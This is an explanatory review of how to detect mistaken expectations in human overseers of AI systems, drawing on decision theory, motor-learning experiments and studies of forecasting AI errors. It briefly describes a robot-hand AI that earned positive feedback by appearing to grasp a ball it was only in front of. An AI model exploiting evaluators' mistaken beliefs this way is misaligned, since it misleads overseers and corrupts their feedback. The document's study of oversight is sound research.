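# Detecting when human overseers hold a mistaken model of the AI they supervise

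## What an overseer's model is and when it counts as mistaken

An overseer is a person who monitors an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can approve, correct or stop what it does. Examples include a radiologist who checks the findings of scan-reading software and an engineer who approves or rejects the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software over many steps. Overseers cannot check everything, so they check where they expect trouble. An overseer with wrong expectations can therefore be diligent and still miss harmful errors. Research relevant to detecting wrong expectations comes from several fields, including movement science, experiments with AI advisers and accident investigation, but only a small part of it concerns the AI agents now in use.

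### Monitoring, intervening and predicting

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight in terms of two activities, monitoring and intervening, and describes them as a loop. The overseer gathers information, weighs the risk against the goals of oversight, chooses an action (which can be doing nothing), carries it out, and checks what changed. The paper treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer collects cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify intervening. The loop runs at more than one level, from a radiologist correcting a single report to a developer watching for a slow decline across many reports.

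Every oversight decision relies on a prediction about the AI. An overseer who approves a change without reading it predicts that the change is sound, or at least that any fault in it will matter less than the time saved. An overseer who stops an agent halfway predicts that its next steps would do more harm than the interruption. Even a careful overseer has to choose which of forty altered files to open, and that choice depends on a prediction about where the faults are likely to be.

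These forecasts rest on the overseer's model, which is their set of expectations about what the AI will do and where it will fail. The overseer may not have put these expectations into words or numbers. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal formal version, a function m that assigns each input x "true" if the person trusts the AI to get it right and "false" otherwise. The AI's error boundary separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, and m is the person's guess at where that boundary lies.

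### When skipping a review pays

Suppose an overseer can review each change that a coding agent proposes. A review catches every error but counts as a loss of 1, and a missed error counts as a loss of 20. If the agent is right with probability p, skipping the review has an average loss of 20 × (1 − p), while reviewing always has a loss of 1. The two losses are equal when 1 − p = 1/20, so skipping is better only if the agent is right more than 95% of the time.

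If the overseer believes that the agent is right 97% of the time when the true rate is 90%, the overseer expects skipping a review to lose 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 on average. That is less than the 1 lost by reviewing, so the overseer skips. The actual average loss is 20 × 0.10 = 2 per change, instead of the 1 lost by reviewing.

An overseer who put the rate at 80% would be even further from the truth, off by ten points rather than seven, but would lose nothing by it. This overseer expects to lose 4 by skipping a review, so they review every change, as someone who knew the true rate would. The error is harmless for now, but it would matter if the agent improved. At a true rate of 98%, the expected loss from skipping a review is only 0.4, and the overseer would still be reviewing every change at a loss of 1 each.

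A mistaken model is therefore an overseer's model whose predictions differ from the AI's actual behaviour enough to make the overseer's decisions worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly measures errors by the payoff a person loses. In an extreme case it describes, neither the human's judgement nor the AI's carries any information, so how often the person follows the AI makes no difference, and measuring the distance from some ideal rate of following it would mislead. Under this definition, the same belief can be a mistake in one job but not in another. If a missed error meant a loss of 5 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 80%, and the overseer who believed 97% would be right to skip. A quiz on the AI's accuracy is not enough to identify the overseers whose errors matter, because the examiner also has to know the losses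 involved.

The example is deliberately crude. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, allow the person to check with more or less effort s, where effort s catches an error with probability φ(s). The net gain from checking work that the AI has done is

(1 − p_a) × ((b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a is the AI's success rate and p_w the worker's own, b the benefit of success and ℓ the loss from failure, C_w the cost of redoing the task and C_v(s) the cost of the check. If checks never miss, the worker never fails and C_w = 0, then setting b + ℓ = 20 and C_v = 1 gives the simple case, 20 × (1 − p_a) − 1. The overseer's model enters through the factor 1 − p_a, so someone who overrates the AI undervalues checking at every level of effort. Huang and colleagues also show that the best course of action can change abruptly when abilities change only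 slightly. In the simple case, a slight change in belief has the same effect. An overseer whose estimate of p_a rises from 94% to 96% goes from reviewing everything to reviewing nothing.

### Trust, reliance, attention and skill

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable, a definition that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) adopts. In *Trust in automation* (2004), they argue that trust guides people's reliance when automation is too complex for them to understand completely. Trust can therefore stand in for an overseer's model where that model is incomplete, but it doesn't predict what the AI will do in any particular case.

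Reliance is the act of accepting the AI's work or letting it proceed without a check. Over-reliance is relying on the AI when checking would do better, and under-reliance is checking when relying would do better. Guo and colleagues define a person's level of reliance as the probability that they follow the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. This definition works in experiments that record the person's own answer beforehand, but the overseer of a long coding run seldom has an answer to compare with the AI's.

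An overseer's attention and skill are also distinct from their model of the AI. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether overseers have the relevant information, notice the cues in it, interpret those cues correctly, and can then act. An overseer's prior beliefs shape the interpretation, but the other three conditions can fail even when those beliefs are accurate.

Take an engineer who oversees the coding agent from the example, with its true rate of 90%.

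- **The model fails.** The engineer believes 97%, reads code well, stays alert, and skips reviews because the belief recommends it.
- **Trust fails.** After one embarrassing outage the engineer loathes the agent and would give it the lowest mark on any questionnaire, yet still predicts its errors well and reviews the right changes. The opposite also happens: as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes, a person may place high trust in a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice.
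- **Reliance fails.** The engineer knows that the rate is 90% and skips anyway, because the deadline is the engineer's problem and most of the damage is someone else's. If only 5 of the 20 falls on the engineer, a skipped review costs the engineer 0.5 and a review costs 1. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it requires no false belief.
- **Attention fails.** The engineer expects trouble in a database change, opens it late in the afternoon, and scrolls past the faulty line.
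- **Skill fails.** The engineer looks hard but runs the wrong check, much as the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

All of them except the engineer who merely loathes the agent let the same faulty change through. Their approvals would look the same in a log, which is why it is hard to infer beliefs from actions.

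### One episode or a general tendency

An overseer can be wrong about what the AI has just done, or about what it tends to do. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study beliefs about single episodes. They describe an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so gave the AI positive feedback.

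Lang and Forré formalise the error with features, the high-level properties of an episode that a person cares about. Each feature has an actual strength in the episode and a strength that the evaluator believes it has, based on the available evidence. The evaluator scores the episode by multiplying each feature's believed strength by the value they place on it, then adding the results. Suppose the evaluator values "ball grasped" at 1. If its actual strength is 0 but the evaluator believes it is 1, a worthless episode scores 1. The error lies in the evaluator's belief, not their values. Lang and Forré propose that an analyst who knew the belief could attribute the score to grasping, which the evaluator meant to reward. The work is theoretical, and applying it would require finding out what the evaluator believed.

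A person can be wrong about one episode but right about what to expect in future ones, or the reverse. The evaluator might know that the hand often fakes its grasps and still mistake this fake grasp for a real one. Another evaluator might correctly identify a real grasp in the video but wrongly conclude that the hand has mastered the task. A better camera angle would help the first evaluator but do little for the second.

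Overseers of AI agents can easily be mistaken about individual episodes because a run produces more material than anyone reads. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that effective supervision requires keeping an appropriate mental model of a large and mixed stream of information while the agent works. These errors can also build up into a wrong belief about the agent's tendencies. Suppose the engineer had learned about the coding agent from its end-of-task summaries and had noticed only three in ten of its errors. In 100 changes with ten errors, the engineer would have counted three and calculated a 97% success rate from that incomplete count.

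### Four kinds of mistake

The engineer who believes the figure is 97% has the **overall level** wrong. Mistakes of this kind are often overestimates. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found in its experiments that people tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. This is also the easiest kind of mistake to look for, since the probe (a question or test case that reveals what an overseer expects) can be a simple request for a percentage.

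An overseer can know how often the agent is right overall and still be wrong about its **error boundary**, which separates the tasks it handles reliably from those it doesn't. Suppose four in five of the agent's changes are routine edits, which it gets right 99% of the time, and the rest alter a database, where it is right 54% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. Count each review as a loss of 1 and each missed error as a loss of 20, and assume that review catches every error. An overseer who knows only the overall figure reviews everything, for an average loss of 1 per change. One who knows the boundary reviews only the database changes, which reduces the loss to 0.36. One who has the boundary backwards reviews only the routine edits, and the loss rises to 2.64, which is worse than never reviewing. All three could correctly state the agent's overall accuracy.

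Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who must rely on the AI equally often but picks the best cases to do it in. They call the shortfall discrimination loss. A poor grasp of the boundary produces such a loss, though inattention can too. Some evidence suggests that people find boundaries hard to learn. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users worked with an assistant that judged whether blood vessels in a video were stalled or flowing. When asked whether they knew what types of errors it made, 72% said no or were unsure. Most thought it erred equally on both kinds of vessel, whichever version of the assistant they had used.

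An overseer may also be **wrong about how the system works**. An engineer who thinks that the agent runs the full test suite before every proposal, when it does so only on request, will expect too much of untested changes. Such mistakes do harm by producing wrong predictions, but understanding the mechanism better does not necessarily improve oversight. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained planted spelling and grammar errors. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it worked. The group that heard the explanation scored higher on questions about the system, but their letters contained more language errors (a moderate effect, d = 0.67) and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word.

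That result is tentative because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite. All participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors, so the groups may have differed in how closely they read rather than in what they expected. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat an overseer's fluent explanation of a system as proof that the overseer can foresee its failures.

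Finally, a model may have been **right for an earlier version** of the AI but not for the current one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Although the AI has improved overall and the doctor correctly remembers what she learned, she may now make the wrong decision for some of the patients she felt surest about. By their definition, an AI update (a change to the system itself, announced or not) avoids this harm if the new version is right on every input where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this. When they used more data to retrain a simple classifier that predicts deaths in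 hospital, it became more accurate overall but was right on only 40% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. To catch this kind of mistake, an examiner has to repeat the same probe with the overseer after the AI changes.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law requires part of this. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk AI systems must be supplied to the organisations that use them in a form that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

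The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

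Article 14 governs how providers design and supply a system. It does not require an overseer's expectations to be correct or prescribe a test of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds related weaknesses in the provision on automation bias: the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider could accurately document the coding agent's 90% success rate, and the engineer could still believe it is 97%.

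## Movement experiments: how people learn, misattribute and relearn the behaviour of a tool

An examiner can find out by asking that the engineer believes the figure is 97%. Other expectations are harder to discover because people have never put them into words and may not know they hold them. Movement scientists have measured such expectations for decades. They study the internal model, the nervous system's estimate of how a limb or tool responds to commands, and infer it from how a person's hand moves when a tool changes without warning.

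### Pushing against a force that has gone

In *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994), eight people held the handle of a light robot arm and moved a cursor to targets 10 cm away. With the motors off, their hands travelled in nearly straight lines. The robot then pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. A resting hand felt no force, so people couldn't tell whether it was on until they moved. Their first reaches with the force on bent off course and ended in a hook as the hand came back towards the target. Over 1,000 reaches the paths straightened again, with most of the improvement in the first half.

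People's paths could have straightened because they had learned the force or because they had tensed the arm, since a stiff arm resists any push. To tell which, the experimenters switched the force off, unannounced, on about one reach in eleven. A stiff arm would have gone straight, but the hands veered to the other side, in roughly a mirror image of the first errors, and they veered further the more the person had practised. This veer, called the aftereffect, occurs because the person is pushing against a force that is no longer there, so its direction and size show what force the nervous system had predicted.

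The participants did not seem to know that they had adapted. Some reported that the first 250 reaches took intense effort and that the effort faded after about 500. By the end, many said that they no longer felt the force. A questionnaire at that point would have missed their expectation of the force, which still shaped every reach.

People can also describe a tool correctly but act on a different prediction. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) used a visuomotor rotation, in which the cursor moves at an angle to the hand. They gave participants an aiming strategy to cancel the rotation, and at first the participants were very accurate. With more practice, their reaches drifted in the direction of the strategy and their errors grew. Taylor and Ivry attribute the drift to an internal model that kept adapting independently of what the participants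 had been told.

An aftereffect can't be interpreted without a baseline. Rezazadeh and Berniker (2019), in *Force field generalization and the internal representation of motor learning*, measured how 80 people pressed sideways on the handle before any of them had experienced the force. In several directions they already pressed as if they were partly countering it, probably because their ordinary reaches were slightly curved. An experimenter who measured only after training would have mistaken this existing bias for a learned expectation of the force.

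### Learning from one reach to the next

The simplest mathematical account of this learning follows a single number, the force that the person expects:

x(n + 1) = a × x(n) + b × (f − x(n))

Here f is the true force, x(n) is the force the person expects on reach n, and f − x(n) is the error. The constant a is the share of the old estimate that the person retains on the next reach, and b is the share of the error that the person corrects.

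If a = 0.98, b = 0.2, the true force is 1 and the person starts with an expectation of 0, their expectation is 0.2 after one reach, 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.356 after two, and about 0.83 after ten. It levels off at b / (1 − a + b) = 0.2 / 0.22, or about 91% of the true force. At that level, forgetting 2% of the expectation on each reach cancels out correcting 20% of the remaining error. A well-practised person therefore still slightly underestimates the force, even when they are careful.

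If the robot now stops pushing, the first reach has an error of 0.91 in the opposite direction, which is the aftereffect. Each further reach leaves 78% of the outdated expectation, so less than half remains after three. If the person sees no errors, however, the expectation fades only through forgetting and takes about 34 reaches to fall by half.

Experimenters can create that second situation with an error clamp. The robot holds the hand in a narrow straight channel, so the person makes almost no sideways error, while sensors record how hard they press against the channel's walls. This measures the person's expectation while barely correcting it.

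### A fast process and a slow one

The single equation can't account for savings, which is faster relearning of something that a person has learned and then apparently unlearned. Once x is back at 0, the equation treats the person as a beginner. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, proposed that two processes learn from the same error. The fast one responds strongly and forgets quickly, and the slow one responds weakly but retains what it has learned. The person's expectation is the sum of the two. With the values that Smith and colleagues fitted to their data, the equations are

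slow(n + 1) = 0.992 × slow(n) + 0.02 × error(n)

fast(n + 1) = 0.59 × fast(n) + 0.21 × error(n)

Suppose a person trains with a force of 1 until learning settles, then makes 15 reaches against an equal force in the opposite direction, and then makes 15 more in an error clamp. The equations give these values:

| Stage | Slow | Fast | Expected force |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
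| After 15 reaches with the force reversed | 0.27 | −0.44 | −0.17 |
| After 15 more reaches without error | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The old expectation returns without being taught again. Smith and colleagues tested this prediction on 14 people, who learned one force and then spent 15 reaches on the opposite one. On the first clamped reaches, they either barely pressed or pressed in the direction suited to the second force. Within 10 to 20 reaches, they were again pressing as the first force had required, although a single-rate model predicts no such rebound. The rebound then slowly faded.

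The same two equations explain savings, because the slow process is still partly adapted to the first force when that force returns. They also explain why people take longer to learn a force after practising its opposite.

A reading near zero can therefore mean that a person has no expectation, or that they have two that cancel out, one of which may be conscious. *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* explains that people can appear to have unlearned a rotation when they are deliberately aiming to one side to offset an older adaptation. Experimenters can tell the difference by removing the feedback and asking people to reach straight for the target, which takes away the deliberate aiming.

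Smith and colleagues point out that two arrangements fit their data equally well. The fast and slow processes might both learn directly from the error, or the fast process might learn from the error and the slow process from the fast one. The two arrangements can produce exactly the same movements, so reaching experiments with healthy people could not tell them apart.

### Blaming the tool or the arm

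When someone makes an error while reaching with a robotic tool, the cause may be the robot or their own arm. *Reach adaptation* (Kluzik, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2008) investigated which of these people learn about. Once the robot is removed, someone who attributed the errors to it should reach normally, whereas someone who revised the internal model of their own arm will still show an aftereffect. *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings* describes a comparison in which aftereffects in free reaches were larger when the robot's force had built up gradually than when it had started suddenly.

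In another experiment described there, people who had adapted to a gradual force made initial errors about twice as large with their untrained hand as people who had adapted to a sudden one. That fits the same interpretation, since knowledge about a tool should help either hand, while a correction to one arm should help only that arm. Slow changes resemble tiredness or a bad day, and people seem to attribute them to themselves.

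Past errors also affect how people assign blame for a new one. In an experiment described in *Motor Control*, people steered one cursor with both hands, which they could not see, while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path. The non-dominant hand made more of the correction and adapted more afterwards. In follow-up experiments, the hand with more recent errors learned more. Assigning blame this way is sensible, but it picks out the wrong hand whenever the usually reliable one is at fault.

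What people are told can also change what they blame for an error. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) rotated the cursor by an extra half degree per reach, up to 70 degrees, and then reduced the rotation to 25. Participants did not see where the cursor had landed until 1.5 seconds after each movement, but they compensated well. At three points the experimenters removed the feedback and told participants to reach straight for the target, and their hands were still off by 10 to 14 degrees. Wang and colleagues interpret this remaining deviation as the part of the error that participants had attributed to their own bodies.

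They then repeated the experiment with two explanations. One group heard in detail how the rotation would grow. The other heard only that people tend to drift in the direction of a repeated movement, especially when they can't see their hand. During training, both groups compensated about equally well and experienced similar errors. In the test without feedback, the remainder was 6.4 degrees smaller than in the first experiment for the group that knew about the rotation, and 9.2 degrees larger for the group that expected to drift. The second group also skipped a demonstration in which the others practised with a sudden rotation, so the explanation wasn't quite the only difference. Even so, people who performed alike during training had drawn different conclusions about what was wrong, and only the test without feedback showed this.

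### Sudden and gradual change

People can adapt their movements to a gradual change without adjusting their judgements to match. In *Gradual exposure to Coriolis force induces sensorimotor adaptation*, the experimenters rotated participants so that a slowly growing sideways force deflected their reaches. The participants' movements adapted, but their judgements of which objects lay within reach did not change significantly. In an earlier experiment with a sudden force, the judgements had shifted as well. The aftereffects in the two groups did not differ significantly, so weaker motor learning under the gradual force is not an obvious explanation. However, this comparison is between two separate studies, and a small difference could have gone undetected.

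Gradual change can help people learn a skill. Ludolph, Giese and Ilg (2017), in *Interacting Learning Processes during Skill Acquisition*, had 30 people balance a virtual pole on a cart for 90 minutes. Half began with weak gravity, which makes the pole fall slowly. Gravity then rose slightly after each success until it reached the level the other half faced from the start. The median time to a first success was 2.8 minutes in the gradual group and 24.2 minutes in the other. In the last five minutes, when gravity was the same for everyone, the gradual group still kept the pole up longer.

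Nonetheless, just after each increase in gravity, participants dropped the pole sooner and made their corrections later, reacting to its fall instead of anticipating it as they had before. Then they recovered. In this task, a change in the tool showed up in the timing of people's actions as well as in their results.

The experiment doesn't show how well people would follow a change they had no reason to notice, because gravity rose only after a success and a falling pole unmistakably signals an error. The gradual group also had more early successes, and in both groups people who succeeded often at the start did better at the end, so practice at succeeding may explain much of the gradual group's advantage.

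### How far the learning spreads

People who have learned how a tool behaves in one situation may apply little or none of that learning in another. Rezazadeh and Berniker trained each participant to reach in one of eight directions, then tested them in the other seven. The training helped mainly in neighbouring directions. Earlier experiments had usually found no benefit more than 45 degrees from the trained direction.

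Learning spreads more widely across places. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi trained people on one side of the workspace and found aftereffects on the other side, where they had never felt the force. One typical participant moved almost normally when the force on the new side turned the shoulder and elbow as it had during training, but poorly when it pushed the hand in the same directions as before. The participants had carried over what they learned about the force's effect on their joints, even those who had trained with a force that depended only on the hand's velocity and followed the same rule on both sides of the workspace.

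Prior knowledge greatly speeds up learning. Ingram, Howard and colleagues (2011), in *A Single-Rate Context-Dependent Learning Process Underlies Rapid Adaptation to Familiar Object Dynamics*, gave people a virtual object that looked and behaved like a small hammer. People pushed in the right direction to steady it before they had felt its weight, and they needed only a few trials to judge how hard to push. People typically need tens to hundreds of trials to learn unfamiliar forces. Even with the hammer, people applied what they learned about its weight mainly to orientations close to the one they had practised.

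A label is often not enough to keep two tools apart. Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022) recount in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* that people who learn two opposite disturbances marked by different colours confuse them badly, and that some confusion remains after ten days of practice. Avraham and colleagues got arbitrary signals to work by making a tone or a light the cue to move, so that the signal came a fraction of a second before the feedback. After 600 reaches, participants aimed about one degree differently depending on the signal. The effect was no larger in those who had noticed the connection between signal and feedback.

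### A changed tool or a different one

The equations above assume one tool to learn about. But a person who picks up an unexpectedly heavy kettle concludes that this one is full, not that kettles have become heavier. Heald and colleagues introduced the contextual inference model, or COIN, which includes this kind of inference in motor learning. In COIN, a learner keeps a separate memory for each context, estimates from cues and errors how probable each context is, and acts on a mixture of the memories weighted by those probabilities. An error can therefore lead the learner to revise a memory, switch to another one, or start a new one.

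A small calculation shows why the switch can be slow. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that the robot is still pushing as before, and then makes a reach whose outcome is four times as likely if the robot has stopped. The odds that it has stopped rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A second such reach raises the probability to 64%, and a third to 88%. If the outcomes are noisy, and each is only 1.2 times as likely if the robot has stopped, the learner needs 13 reaches before the robot is more likely to have stopped than not.

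Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023), in *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, simulated this with a simplified version of COIN. When the force disappeared after 20 trials, simulated learners with a reliable cue switched at once, and those without one took longer. Some of the learners without a reliable cue missed the change altogether when their sense of the hand's position was also noisy. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel argue that this is also why people switch more slowly and less reliably between conditions that differ only a little.

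The 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues support COIN for one part of motor learning and count against it for another. They distinguish implicit aiming, which affects which movement a person chooses, from implicit recalibration, which adjusts how the movement comes out. Both operate without awareness. Recalibration responds to errors even when participants know that they do not control the cursor and try to ignore it. Delaying feedback by 1.5 seconds nearly eliminates recalibration but leaves aiming intact.

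The two processes behaved differently when a disturbance returned. With delayed feedback, people learned a 30-degree rotation faster the second time, as COIN predicts for a context they recognise. With an immediate cursor that they could not control, they learned more slowly the second time.

In the delayed condition, people lost 35% of their adaptation over the first one-minute break and about 15% over each later one, which fits a learner who is growing surer of the context. In the other condition, they lost about 4 degrees over every break, as a model of the cerebellum without any contexts predicts. The cerebellar model failed on the delayed-feedback data, but Wang and colleagues could not run COIN on the other condition, because COIN infers contexts from the relation between hand and cursor, and that condition had no such relation.

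*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account from control theory. Its model has a fast response to error, a component that estimates any lasting disturbance, and a slower component that gradually learns from that estimate. It can also switch abruptly between components when the cursor disappears or the instructions change. Recent work has explained sudden changes in behaviour as inferences about context, but in this model they can arise when a different component takes control of the movement. Researchers have to rule out such a switch before they treat a sudden change in behaviour as evidence that a person believes the tool has changed.

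### Errors that survive experience

In the experiments described so far, people learned from their errors, though imperfectly, but some wrong expectations last through years of experience. In 1980 Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball travels in a straight line once it leaves the tube, but many students, including some who had studied physics, drew it continuing to curve. Those who made this error behaved as if the tube had given the ball a tendency to keep turning for a while.

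These students had presumably spent their lives throwing and catching things. A person can time a catch well without stating a rule about motion, so nothing may happen to correct a false rule. This is the reverse of the force-field experiment, in which people had learned something with their hands that they could not report. Together, the two cases give reason to doubt that people who are skilled with a system will also describe it correctly.

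People can also keep a correction after they no longer need it. In *Hierarchical motor adaptations negotiate failures during force field learning*, Ikegami, Ganesh and colleagues (2021) designed a force that grew towards the end of the reach, so that on the first attempt people missed the target by 11 cm on average. Within a few reaches they had changed their aim enough to hit it, well before they had learned the force itself. When the force stopped, they missed on the other side and corrected again. After 150 reaches without the force, their paths were still slightly bent. People who had trained with forces that bent their path without making them miss went back to their original movements. The experimenters attribute the lasting change to the misses after the force stopped, because participants corrected them by finding a path that worked and, with no further misses, had no reason to change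 it.

### From reaching to overseeing an AI

These findings may not apply to AI oversight, because reaching is a different kind of task. A person learns the size and direction of the error within about a second of each reach. The engineer who approves a change by the coding agent may not hear of a fault for weeks, if ever, and even then learns only that something broke. Motor learning is also partly unconscious, whereas an overseer can read, argue and be given explanations.

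Because of this objection, we can't apply any of the numbers from the movement experiments to engineers. The 45-degree limit and the fitted rates of the two-process model are specific to arms and robot handles. The same is true of the single-rate example, but it does show how strongly the speed and end point of learning depend on how often a person sees the outcome. If the learner saw the error on only one reach in ten, and forgot at the same rate in between, the model's arithmetic puts the expectation between 48% and 57% of the true force, instead of settling at 91%.

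The effect of delay gives a rough way to judge which of the remaining findings apply to overseeing an AI. Feedback about an AI agent nearly always arrives more than 1.5 seconds after the overseer's decision, and recalibration, the most automatic process, hardly operates at that delay. Findings that depend on recalibration, such as the slower relearning with a cursor that people could not control, are therefore unlikely to transfer. The same may be true of the drift that Taylor and Ivry observed. Learning that still works at that delay depends on what people think caused an error and which situation they believe they are in. Overseers of an AI face the same questions. For example, an engineer who gets a bad result from the agent has to decide whether the instructions were unclear, the agent is unreliable, or the provider has changed it.

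Overseers may therefore miss small or gradual changes in an AI more often than abrupt ones, and some may blame their own prompts when the system gets worse, though none of these experiments tested either prediction. The Coriolis experiment suggests that gradual change could be a worse problem for overseers than for people making reaching movements. Participants' hands adjusted to the gradual change even though their judgement did not, and overseers have only their judgement to rely on.

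Telling people about a change can help them adjust faster than trial and error would. In a demonstration before their first experiment, Wang and colleagues told people about a sudden 70-degree rotation and later told them to stop correcting for it, and they stopped almost completely. Telling overseers what will be different after an AI update might likewise change their expectations at once. The experiments with coloured cues suggest that a version number alone may not be enough, although the people in them were learning movements and could not look up what the colour meant.

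The aftereffect is the most useful method to borrow from these experiments. An examiner could record what an overseer checks, change the AI's behaviour without notice in a setting where mistakes do no harm, and see which checks continue after the reason for them has gone. Suppose the coding agent stops making errors in database changes and the engineer keeps reviewing every change. This looks like an aftereffect, but it is weaker evidence of what the person expects than a curved reach is. When a hand veers in the mirror image of its first errors, there are few explanations other than that the person expects the force. The engineer may still expect errors, but may instead be following a company rule or think that another week of checking is worth the small effort.

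## Experiments that ask people to predict an AI's successes and failures

To find out why the engineer still reviews every database change the agent makes, an examiner can ask the engineer how likely the next change is to contain a fault. If the engineer says one in two and the agent no longer makes such errors, the engineer's model of the agent is out of date. If the engineer says one in a hundred, the reviews have some other cause, such as a company rule.

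A standard test of how well people understand an AI system is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the AI's output. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also describes counterfactual simulation, in which the person predicts how the output would change if the input did. An overseer instead needs to predict whether the output will be right.

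### Scoring a prediction

The examiner should ask for a probability, because a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show how confident the person is. In the running example, the engineer should skip a review only if the change has more than a 95% chance of being right. An engineer who puts that chance at 60% and one who puts it at 97% would both say the change is probably right, but only the second would skip the review.

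The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome over all cases. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 97% scores 0.0009 if the change works and 0.94 if it fails. The score also gives people no reason to exaggerate, because someone who believes p but states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

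Forecasts are calibrated if they match the frequencies, so that about 90% of the cases a person rates at 90% turn out well. But a person can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about the error boundary. Recall that the coding agent gets 99% of routine edits right and 54% of database changes, and that routine edits make up four fifths of its work. The forecasts of these three engineers all average 90%, which is the agent's true overall rate:

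| Engineer | Forecast for routine edits | Forecast for database changes | Expected Brier score | Average loss per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the boundary | 99% | 54% | 0.058 | 0.36 |
| Always gives the average | 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| Has the boundary backwards | 88% | 98% | 0.106 | 2.64 |

The engineer who always gives the average is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score ranks the three engineers correctly, but the last two differ by only 0.016 although one loses more than twice as much as the other. Scoring each type of task separately shows the problem clearly, because the engineer with the boundary backwards predicts 44 points too high on database changes. Even the engineer who knows the boundary can't score zero, since the agent succeeds on about half of database changes. Raw Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare overseers who work with different AIs.

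Twenty changes picked at random would include only about four database changes, so the examiner should choose equal numbers of each type. That requires the examiner to suspect beforehand that the types differ.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave participants real classification tasks and the help of an AI described as 90% accurate. They drew 10 of the 30 test cases from two subgroups where the AI did much worse, and showed some participants its accuracy on those subgroups. This information improved participants' final decisions in some but not all tasks. It had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown which participants knew about the weak spots.

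### Which error boundaries people can learn

Some boundaries between an AI's successes and failures are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with CAJA, a game in which people decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player either accepts it, gaining 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 if it is wrong, or presses a "compute" button that gives the right answer but earns nothing. An arbitrary rule determines which objects are defective, so players can't use their own expertise. They can only earn money by learning when Marvin errs.

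In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One player first learned to override him on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Until then, the player's model of Marvin's failures was too narrow. Other players can make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on all small objects, which earns them less without causing any visible error.

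Players earned more when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, and they generally earned less when the objects had more features. They learned more slowly when Marvin was sometimes right on objects that matched the error pattern. When Marvin was also wrong 15% of the time on other objects, they barely learned, and the share choosing the best action stayed near 50%.

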